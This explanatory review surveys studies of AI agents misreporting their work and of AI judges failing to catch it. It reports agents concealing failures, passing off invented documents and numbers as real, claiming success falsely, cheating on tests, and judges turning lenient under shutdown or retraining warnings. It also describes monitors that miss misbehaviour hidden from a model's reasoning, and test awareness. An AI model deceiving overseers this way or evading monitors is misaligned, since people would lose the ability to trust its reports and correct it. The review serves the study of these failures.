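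When the requested file was unreadable and the same folder contained one with a similar name, other agents used the second file in 53.6% of runs and presented its contents as coming from the first.

The most serious cases involved invented documents. In two types of task, agents had to download a document and then use it, but had no download tool. When the document existed online, agents hid the failed download 72% of the time, and in 22% of runs they wrote the document themselves and passed it off as the real one. When the document didn't exist, they invented it in about 45% of runs. The invented files included medical records and policy reports, which the agents saved under the requested name and then analysed as if they were genuine.

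Guo and colleagues leniently counted an invented file as honest if either the file or the report hinted that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but consistently labelled them, so its deception rate was 0% on the tasks with a nonexistent document. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's specific training against deception. That training evidently didn't cover every case, since GPT-5 still concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs.

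Guo and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce deception by telling three of the models not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual. Deception fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. The researchers call these reductions limited, which seems too harsh given that the instructions removed about 40% to 60% of the deception. But the prompt is still a weak safeguard, because the agents hid between a quarter and a half of the problems they had been told to report.

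Dropping the required answer format helped nearly as much. Many tasks required the agent to choose from a list of options or reply only with structured data, and removing that requirement lowered the deception rate by 23 to 40 points. A fixed format may leave the agent nowhere to report that the file wouldn't open. This matters for teams of agents because developers often impose fixed formats to make systems more stable. A "could not complete" field would be easy to add, though the study didn't test one.

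### Reports on scientific research

Research gives an agent many more opportunities to misreport. The agent has to choose a method, write the code, run it, interpret the output and describe each of these steps in a paper, and any of those descriptions can differ from what happened.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned published papers into 100 research tasks. Each task gives the agent the prior knowledge and the open question, but not the method or the result. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, so the rates below are out of 800 projects. A judging agent then searched each project's code, logs, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 projects that human experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

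In 72.1% of projects, the report described a method that the code didn't implement, and in 60.5%, it made a claim that no run supported. These two failures come closest to fabricated reports. The most common reporting failure, at 78.1%, was "overclaiming with concealed negative results". This differs from an overclaim as defined here, because the agent usually ran the experiment and then drew too strong a conclusion or hid negative results.

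Invented results were much rarer, and their frequency varied widely between systems. The judge found them in 3 of 100 projects each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. Unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Fei and colleagues point out that evidence of most of the failures was already in the agent's own folder. In 82.5% of projects, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, then reported its conclusion without revising it.

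These rates are high partly because the projects are long, and one instance anywhere in a project is enough for it to count. The judge recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per project. An AI judge checking for 45 kinds of fault will also probably find some that a busy human reader would let pass.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every proposal, with no time limit. They were given the integrity rules, including one that every number had to trace to a log. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most commonly because they claimed work that never happened, didn't match the code, or contained numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol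 on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 135 papers to see what had caused the 84% failure rate, and mostly found problems subtler than wholesale invention.

In the judge's individual verdicts, criteria that compare the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, while criteria aimed at obvious cheating, such as writing the desired answer directly into the program, failed about 1% of the time. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. The worker in the example team overstated its seeds by more, running two and reporting five.

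The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the numbers that were results, 158 traced to the right source and 53 didn't. Among those 53, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic, and the other 6 didn't appear in the files at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. For instance, one paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method.

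The 81% figure suggests that agents don't mostly make up their data, but it is less reliable than it looks because the files contain so many numbers that almost anything matches. When the researchers changed the last digits of real results to make them wrong, 88% of the wrong numbers still matched something. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and the annotators would have had to label it as misattributed. In one of the published examples, a supposed overhead factor of 1.57 matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. The true share of invented numbers could be well above one in five.

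Misattribution can also mean reporting a result the agent didn't obtain. Some papers presented the real result from one seed as an average over several, though no such average existed.

Checking only whether a number appears in the files is a poor test, because it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. A language model that saw the three closest matches for each number did better, but still accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. A simple program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file accepted only 7. However, it confirmed only about a third of the sound numbers, so failing this check is weak evidence that a number is wrong.

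### What developers catch in practice

In all of these studies, researchers set the agents' tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and to sort them by what had gone wrong. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine.

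The agent had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes that developers objected to, or about 3,640 episodes. The share was 26.66% for agents that run from the command line and 20.36% for agents built into a code editor. The share of sessions with a misreport was lower, at most 18% and probably less, since some sessions must have had more than one.

That figure counts only the false reports that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. It leaves out cases where the developer believed the agent or fixed the problem without complaining. The real rate of misreporting is therefore probably higher, but the study provides no estimate of how much higher. Over time, misreporting also made up a larger share of the episodes while episodes overall became less frequent, so it is unclear whether misreporting became more or less common.

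### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming full coverage or omitting the gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Passing off an invented file as a download | Attempts to fetch a nonexistent document | About 45% |
| Fei and colleagues | At least one claim that no run supports | 800 research projects | 60.5% |
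| Lee and colleagues | Failing any integrity criterion | 135 papers | 84.4% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | A number without the right source | 211 hand-labelled results | 25% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported status | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback | 22.6% |

Much of the variation comes from how often agents fail to finish. The rate that a reader of reports experiences is a product of two others:

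share of reports that mislead = share of jobs left incomplete × share of incomplete jobs that the agent misreports

In OverclaimBench, agents left 67.9% of jobs incomplete and misreported 80.4% of those, so about 54.6% of all their reports were misleading. Guo and colleagues blocked every task, so every job was left incomplete. In everyday use, the share of incomplete jobs may be far lower. If an agent left 10% of its jobs incomplete and misreported them at the OverclaimBench rate, about 8% of its reports would be misleading. Difficulty also affects this figure mainly by changing how many jobs are left incomplete, though it may also affect how often agents misreport them, since doing a long and tedious job takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

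The reported rate depends just as much on the unit of counting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 20%. Each paper had to pass all of its roughly 18 criteria, so a 20% failure rate per criterion became an 84% failure rate per paper. Narrower definitions also give lower rates, and some miss whole categories. For example, a test for false success wouldn't catch an agent's report on a proof it never opened.

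The official judge for *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6-Astra, which was also the agent with the best score. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first as a group, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the absolute pass rate clearly depends on the judge. When developers are the judges, they know what they wanted but see only the misreports they happen to come across.

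### Which rates carry over to ordinary use

For short programming sessions with a person present, the benchmark rates are almost certainly too high. The field data fit this setting best and give a rough minimum of one noticed misreport every six sessions, though many of the agents are now old. Guo and colleagues' rates apply only when something blocks the task, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

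The OverclaimBench rate of 55% is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who asks an agent to review hundreds of files and gets back a one-page summary. For other kinds of work, the 80% figure probably generalizes better than the 68%, because how often agents finish depends on the job, while every model in the study hid gaps in its work more often than not. But the 80% figure varied a lot between scenarios, and the rate may well be lower when a user explicitly asks about problems.

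The example team's experiments are most like the research benchmarks, so its lead should expect most long write-ups to contain at least one statement that doesn't match the logs, even though most of the individual numbers are probably fine. The field data came from corrections developers made when they read an agent's claim and objected to it. The lead can't count on such corrections because she reads only about 5% of the write-ups.

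## What do AI reviewers and coordinating agents do with a false report?

The lead in the example team reads so few write-ups that the AI reviewer has to catch most of the false ones. Suppose a worker did two training runs but writes that the filter helped in all five. The reviewer could approve this write-up for any of three reasons. It may have doubts but want to agree because it knows what result the lead hopes for. It may believe that all five runs happened because the write-up is detailed and confident. Or it may read critically but share the worker's blind spots, and so miss an error that a different reader would notice.

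These causes need different remedies. Withholding the lead's brief removes a reason to agree, but a credulous reviewer would still believe that the five runs took place. A reviewer that opened the transcript would see that the runs were missing. Neither step helps much if the reviewer and the worker misunderstand the same statistical test. Most experiments record only that a judge approved something it should have rejected, so the best clue to the cause is usually which change to the set-up changes the verdict.

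### Judges that believe the closing message

The most detailed evidence on deceived judges comes from customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs of the tau2-bench benchmark, in which agents from eight model families handled simulated requests to an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with what the task required, so nothing the agent writes can affect the result.

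The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's last message reported a success that hadn't happened, such as a refund that wasn't in the database. The agent reported the failure in 753 runs, and the other 361 were ambiguous. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason privately that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Since the agents usually succeeded, only about 6% of all runs were false successes.

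Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate email, payment and other apps, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This figure covers a fairly narrow set of runs, because the models are old (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) and Advani excluded both runs with no status and two agent designs that always record success.

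Could an AI judge have caught the false successes? Five models read a sample of the customer-service runs, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and gave their confidence. Advani converted each answer into a suspicion score s and measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one false success and one real success at random,

AUROC = P(s_false > s_real) + ½ · P(s_false = s_real)

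A judge's score is the probability that it is more suspicious of the false report in a pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several combinations of judge and prompt scored slightly below 0.5. Checklists and instructions to go step by step made little difference, and three judges that received the full task specification scored between 0.53 and 0.63.

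The judges seem to have relied on how the agent described the outcome. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 when Advani deleted the agent's closing message and 0.576 with it. Four of the five judges did better without the message. The comparison used only about 200 runs, so some of this could be chance.

Comparing false successes with honest failures gives clearer evidence. With every judge and every prompt, the honest failure looked worse in 70–82% of pairs, even though the agent failed in both cases. A judge that looked only at the outcome should be equally suspicious of both. Removing the explicit markers of failure from the honest runs did not eliminate the effect.

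This is a serious problem if a company trains agents on such scores, because an agent that failed would score higher by claiming success than by admitting the failure. That fits well with Greenblatt's suspicion that poor grading causes much of the overselling he sees, although Advani didn't train any agents on the judges' scores.

The paper also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is much weaker evidence. That test set contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would have marked every run as a failure and scored around 0.5. The customer-service comparison doesn't have this flaw because it included real successes.

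The runs did contain usable clues. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the customer-service runs, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people reviewed 10% of runs, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes and the best judge to 13%. But half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on the airline runs and tested it on the shop runs, or the reverse. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the judges never saw. Newer judges may do better, since all five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

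### When someone else can see the result

In the telecoms part of the benchmark, false successes made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% for the airline and about 47% for the shop. The airline and shop customers can't look at the database, so they can't check what the agent tells them. The telecoms customer, which is also a language model, is troubleshooting a device and can check its state independently. If the agent wrongly claims to have fixed the device, the customer may correct it immediately.

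It's plausible that the second party's ability to check made the agents more honest, but Advani presents this as a hypothesis because the 3% comes from 15 cases in a single domain that differs from the others in many ways. For example, agents failed about 11% of the telecoms tasks but 22% of the others. The method for labelling false successes may also have affected the result, since it searched closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and mentions of refunds, which probably suit bookings and returns better than troubleshooting. A proper test would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

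### Papers about experiments that never happened

A research write-up is longer than a message about a refund, and its author has more ways to make it convincing. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data and used one of five strategies to make each paper more persuasive: claiming huge improvements, choosing favourable comparisons, adding elaborate statistics, polishing the presentation, or hiding a gap in a proof. A sixth set of papers combined all five.

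Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores. To set two acceptance thresholds, they had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One threshold was the score above which a real submission had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by the human reviewers. The other, stricter threshold was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

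The panel accepted 82% of the papers with huge claimed improvements at the lower threshold and 67% at the stricter one. By this measure, the invented papers did about twice as well as real submissions. Favourable comparisons were the least effective strategy, with acceptance rates of 49% and 32%. Papers that combined all the strategies had rates of 69% and 52%.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31–52% of papers, depending on the strategy. But o3, which raised by far the most concerns, still gave accepting scores to 26–52% of the papers it had questioned. The other two models often did the same, though they raised too few concerns for their percentages to be informative.

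When a reviewer writes down its suspicion of fabrication but still recommends acceptance, a simple explanation is that it treated the suspicion as one consideration among many, including clarity and significance. The reviewer wasn't fully deceived, since it recorded its doubts, and it wasn't obviously sycophantic, since no one in the prompt was hoping for acceptance. A coordinating agent that reads only the score would never learn about those doubts.

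Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. This raised the share of papers with at least one concern from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, because the test set mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones. The reviewers' labels were still poor, with an accuracy of 67% for o3, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 46% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. When o3 only had to look for fabrication and didn't have to write a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

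These results don't show that AI reviewers are unable to catch invented work in general. The reviewers saw only the paper, and nobody can establish from text alone whether an experiment was run. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison. It used a writer that had been told to fabricate, whereas most of the false reports described so far came from agents trying to do a normal task.

The restriction to the paper is realistic for outside reviewers, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. A company reviewing its own agents already has the transcripts, so it can do much better if the reviewer reads them instead of relying on the write-up.

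### Lenient verdicts on unchanged work

An experimenter can separate leniency from deception by keeping the work the same and changing only what the judge is told about its situation. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Over Content*, using 1,520 answers to prompts from two safety benchmarks and one general quality benchmark. The answers included clearly fine responses, refusals, openly harmful responses, and subtly harmful or misleading ones. Three open-weight judges (models anyone can download) labelled every answer as safe or unsafe.

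Each judge saw every answer under four conditions. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The researchers then measured how much the share of "unsafe" labels changed.

On HarmBench, one of the two safety benchmarks, all three judges labeled fewer subtly harmful answers "unsafe" under every warning, by between 2.3 and 9.8 percentage points. The largest change on either benchmark was a drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, after the judge DeepSeek-R1-32B was told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. On the other safety benchmark, the direction of the change varied.

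Gupta and colleagues say that 58 of 72 combinations on the two safety benchmarks showed leniency, but this count includes combinations with no change. Their detailed tables show that 46 became more lenient, 10 didn't change and 16 became stricter. Gupta and colleagues also report an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the warning, but a simple average of the detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6. The tendency toward leniency still looks real, but it is small and less consistent than the paper suggests.

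It's also unclear whether this is sycophancy, since nobody in the prompt said which verdict they wanted. A judge might plausibly be lenient to spare another model from a shutdown, but the warning about deployment to millions of users should have made it more careful. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the judges to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. The experiment didn't test an equally long but irrelevant addition to the prompt, so the extra text itself may have had some effect.

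The leniency was hard to see, which is the most troubling detail for an overseer. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences. In the example team, information that the reviewer's approvals become training data could shift its verdicts slightly without leaving any sign in its explanations.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with sycophancy between agents, which it defines as excessive agreement with another agent that puts harmony ahead of the assigned job. On this definition, a sycophantic judge echoes a polished or confident answer despite its substantive errors. This is a useful description of what goes wrong, but it combines two of the causes above. A judge that repeats a confident answer because it mistakes the answer for a correct one has been deceived,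 and may have no tendency to agree with other agents.

In their experiments, two or three models debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and a judge then chose one debater's answer. The disagreement collapse rate measured how often a debate failed to end with the right answer when the debaters had initially disagreed and at least one had been right. In two-agent debates, it was 55–86% without a judge and 36–46% with one. The judge clearly helped, but choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would fail 50% of the time, so the judge did not do much better than chance.

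GPT-5-mini then rated how far each judge had echoed the debaters instead of reasoning independently. Judges with higher ratings also had higher collapse rates, with a correlation of 0.64. For the debaters, the correlation between echoing and abandoning correct answers was 0.90. This evidence is weaker than it appears because GPT-5-mini's instructions described a sycophantic judge as one that puts agreement ahead of "correct judgment". The rating may therefore partly measure whether the judge was wrong, which would make it correlate with wrong decisions almost automatically.

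However, an experiment in the same paper suggests that a tendency to agree doesn't cause most of the judge's mistakes. The researchers wrote eight system prompts for the judge, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. If a tendency to agree were the main cause, the peacemaker should have done noticeably worse, but accuracy barely changed across the prompts. On a test of common-sense reasoning, for example, it stayed around 86–87%.

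However, a judge in a debate has no obvious party to please, because the debaters contradict each other and no human lead has a preferred answer. The reviewer in the example team, by contrast, reads one worker's account of a result that the lead already wants. The study therefore provides little evidence about sycophancy towards a person in charge. The effects of user opinions and pushback described earlier are more relevant to that case.

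### Mistakes that models share

An independent, sceptical reviewer can still fail if it finds the same wrong answers convincing as the agent it reviews. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) was one of the earlier papers to show that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on a much larger scale.

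They used the recorded answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. Two good models will agree on many questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models picked the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, pairs picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

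Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across developers. Some of this may be less alarming than it looks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more than random choice predicts. And if an answer key is mistaken, two excellent models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

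Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders of other models. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. This is similar to the usual arrangement, in which a strong model reviews the work of cheaper ones.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

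effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous agreement among them is therefore much less reassuring than agreement among nine independent judges.

The obvious remedy is to choose a reviewer from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged the same true and false statements. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

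false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. Using one of their methods, the researchers measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family, which raises the figure to about 9.8%. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which gives about 8.2%. If the checkers are from the same family but one accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept about 6.3%.

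The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. By one method, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. By another, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. A reviewer's accuracy on the relevant kind of work therefore probably matters more than who built the model. However, both methods read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer, and the models judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

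Shared errors matter a lot when a worker's reasoning is flawed. Smyth and colleagues found runs in which an agent restated a faulty proof step in its correct textbook form and certified it, and a reviewer that has learned the same textbook proof could easily do the same. But if a worker fabricates a report of five runs when it did two, any reviewer that opens the transcript can count them, however similar its training was to the worker's. Shared habits are more likely to matter before that point, if neither model checks the transcript.

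For false claims about work done, deception is therefore probably the most common of the three causes so far. Advani's judges preferred false claims of success to honest reports of failure when no one had asked for good news, while the leniency that Gupta and colleagues measured amounted to only a few points. This ranking is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, and none of them gave a reviewer both a fabricated report and a boss who hoped it was true. In that case, the two failures would probably reinforce each other, since a reviewer has less reason to open the transcript when the claim is what the boss wants to hear.

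### Where the report goes next

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that separate AI reviewers were worth having on long projects, and that they often told a worker its write-up greatly oversold the results. But they were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them what kind to look for. When a reviewer objected that something was missing, the worker would call it future work or a documented limitation, or cite a time limit that didn't exist, and the reviewer often accepted the excuse. Workers were much more responsive to a human, even when the human only gave a hint.

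He also noticed that when workers launched their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to softer reviews. Reviewers' assessments of quality could also correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Someone who runs several agents in parallel and keeps the one with the best review could therefore end up selecting for cheating.

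In one case, an agent used a result obtained by cheating even though it wasn't deceived. Greenblatt had several agents working separately to improve a numerical score, and asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had got a much better score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent combined it with the others and tuned the result without clearly flagging the cheating. When Greenblatt asked about cheating, the agent immediately said that there had been some. A careful reader could have worked this out from its summary, but he hadn't read it that closely, and he wasted time on the merged version.

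None of the three causes fits this case neatly. The agent may have preferred not to give bad news, which would be close to sycophancy. It may equally have treated merging as its whole job and left someone else to judge whether the work was legitimate. Greenblatt saw similar behaviour with a dataset whose questions gave away part of the answer. The agent displayed samples without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. These are one person's experiences, so they show that this happens but not how often.

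A coordinating agent can also pass on a false claim without knowing it's false. The preliminary measurements on Opus 5 mentioned earlier suggest that it can relay subagents' claims to users unverified. They are the most direct evidence of this in a recent model, but there is no public rate. The relayed claim may also sound more certain than it should. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If a coordinator does this with a subagent's result, the lead won't see the doubt that might have prompted her to check.

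The same thing can happen when an agent announces a result to a whole group. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked announcements on a platform they run, where a coordinating account tells the other agents which defects it has fixed. They identified ten claims about specific code changes and searched for each one. They found eight of the changes in the code they searched, six of them in the file that the announcement named.

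Lei and Lei conclude that 40% of the claims failed verification, but their study doesn't clearly show that any of the ten fixes was missing. Of the four that failed, two were in a different file from the one named, and a third was in a directory outside the search. The fourth had apparently been in the named file all along, and the researchers couldn't reproduce their negative result. The study also isn't good evidence of how often AI agents lie about repairs, because it checked only ten claims, the researchers were examining their own system, and the human author operated the account that made the announcements.

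It is better evidence that the details of a completion claim can be unreliable even when someone has done the work. The study didn't track what the other agents did with the announcements, but any agent that believed them would have looked for two of the ten fixes in the wrong file.

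## Are newer models improving on one failure faster than the other?

Many of the models in these experiments already have successors, which their developers describe as better behaved. The published evidence of improvement is stronger for false reports than for sycophancy, mostly because false reports are easier to count. Developers also measure the two failures too differently to directly compare how fast each is declining.

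### What developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of misreported work. The first measures how often a model's final message misleads the user after a coding task, for example by claiming that it ran a check it never ran or that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. The second test gives the model a task that calls for a search when the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this about ten times as often as Astra.

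GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, seems to have improved even more. On slightly updated versions of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times as high as GPT-6 Sol's.

These ratios don't measure how often the models mislead people in normal use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they encourage dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products include.

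OpenAI also estimated how the models would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra redo the last turn of each conversation, while a language model simulated the tools. An AI monitor then flagged misbehavior and rated its severity from 0 to 4. False claims of success usually fall at the mild end of that scale. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for Astra, a 30% drop. Deception was among the categories that declined.

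A 30% drop is much smaller than a fourfold drop, though the flags cover many kinds of misbehavior besides false reports. GPT-6 Sol did particularly well on the coding test, but its mild flags fell by only about 25%. A large improvement on tasks that encourage lying is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model improves in everyday work.

The card's alignment section has no test of sycophancy. The closest test elsewhere in the card uses simulated conversations about emotional reliance. Astra also improved on this test, but it measures whether replies break OpenAI's policies, not whether they sacrifice accuracy to please the user.

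In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy and hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But it also mentions "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that some of the flattery may have given way to excessive negativity. That would be only a partial improvement in a reviewer, since rejecting sound work is also an error. *One Bias After Another* found a similar trade-off in reward models.

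On misreported work, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about Anthropic's system card for those models, says that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the models improved over time, because Fable is a more powerful line of models than Sonnet. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behavior, including deception, was low but similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

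The table shows these results and how often the models showed signs of recognizing a test. A blank cell means there is no comparable figure, not that the model did well.

| Model | Sycophancy | Misreported work | Awareness of being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | | | 43% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 36% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | | | 35% of audit transcripts |
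| Claude Opus 5 | | | 32% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 4.6% of code summaries dishonest | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | "Markedly improved" on Sonnet 4.6 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 65.2% of code summaries dishonest | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | About 1/4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in coding | 9.6% of simulated staff tasks |
| GPT-6 Sol | | About 1/8 of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in coding | 4.8% of simulated staff tasks |
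| GPT-5.6 Sol | | Baseline for the two rows above | 2.8% of simulated staff tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | | Claimed to finish an impossible task in 29% of samples | |

The gap between the two middle columns isn't very surprising. A developer can automatically count false claims and penalize them in training, but it needs a judge that can recognize leniency before it can train a reviewer to be less lenient.

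Some outside evidence also suggests that false reports are declining, at least at OpenAI. In Lee and colleagues' research benchmark, GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6-Sol, although GPT-6-Astra was also the judge. There is no similar outside comparison of old and new models for sycophancy towards someone who hopes for a particular result.

### Tasks that can't be done

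An impossible task is a clear test of honest reporting because any claim of success is false. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Two of the tests on Astra are similar, though not identical, and suggest that later models do better.

One is the test with the missing search tool, and the other uses hacking exercises that OpenAI picked because they were extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack but could break into with some effort. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. This test measures cheating, not what the model later writes about its work, but a model that cheats has more misconduct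 it could leave out of its report.

When Astra's private reasoning in these exercises discussed how it was being tested, it was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. That's a sensible question, and a model that considers it during real work may be more likely to admit failure. But it also makes the result harder to interpret. Real tasks are often impossible by accident, because a file is missing or a password has expired, and they don't look like deliberately unsolvable puzzles. A model could learn to report failure honestly on the puzzles and still give a false report when a file is missing.

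### Why a lower rate may not mean less harm

Developers may train against the behavior they measure. OpenAI changed Astra's training at several stages, from the initial data to the grading, and it penalizes the cheating it finds. If the tests resemble the training tasks, scores can improve much more than behavior elsewhere. To guard against this, OpenAI wrote two of its tests of obeying restrictions after Astra had finished training, but it doesn't report doing the same for the two tests of misreported work. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had overfitted to its own metrics, which would partly explain why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed much less aligned in his projects than in their system cards.

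Lower rates can also mean that misbehavior has become harder to see. OpenAI's monitor judged the simulated staff tasks by reading the models' private reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the 30% drop could therefore reflect misbehavior the monitor missed. This is a bigger problem for slanted judgments than for plain false reports, because the monitor can check a false report against the agent's actions, but the reasoning may be the only clue that a judgment is slanted.

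Another possibility is that the models behave better because they recognize the test. In the simulated staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement in serious misbehavior. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3, close to the 53% in the full set. But this check could only exclude tasks where a model put its awareness into words.

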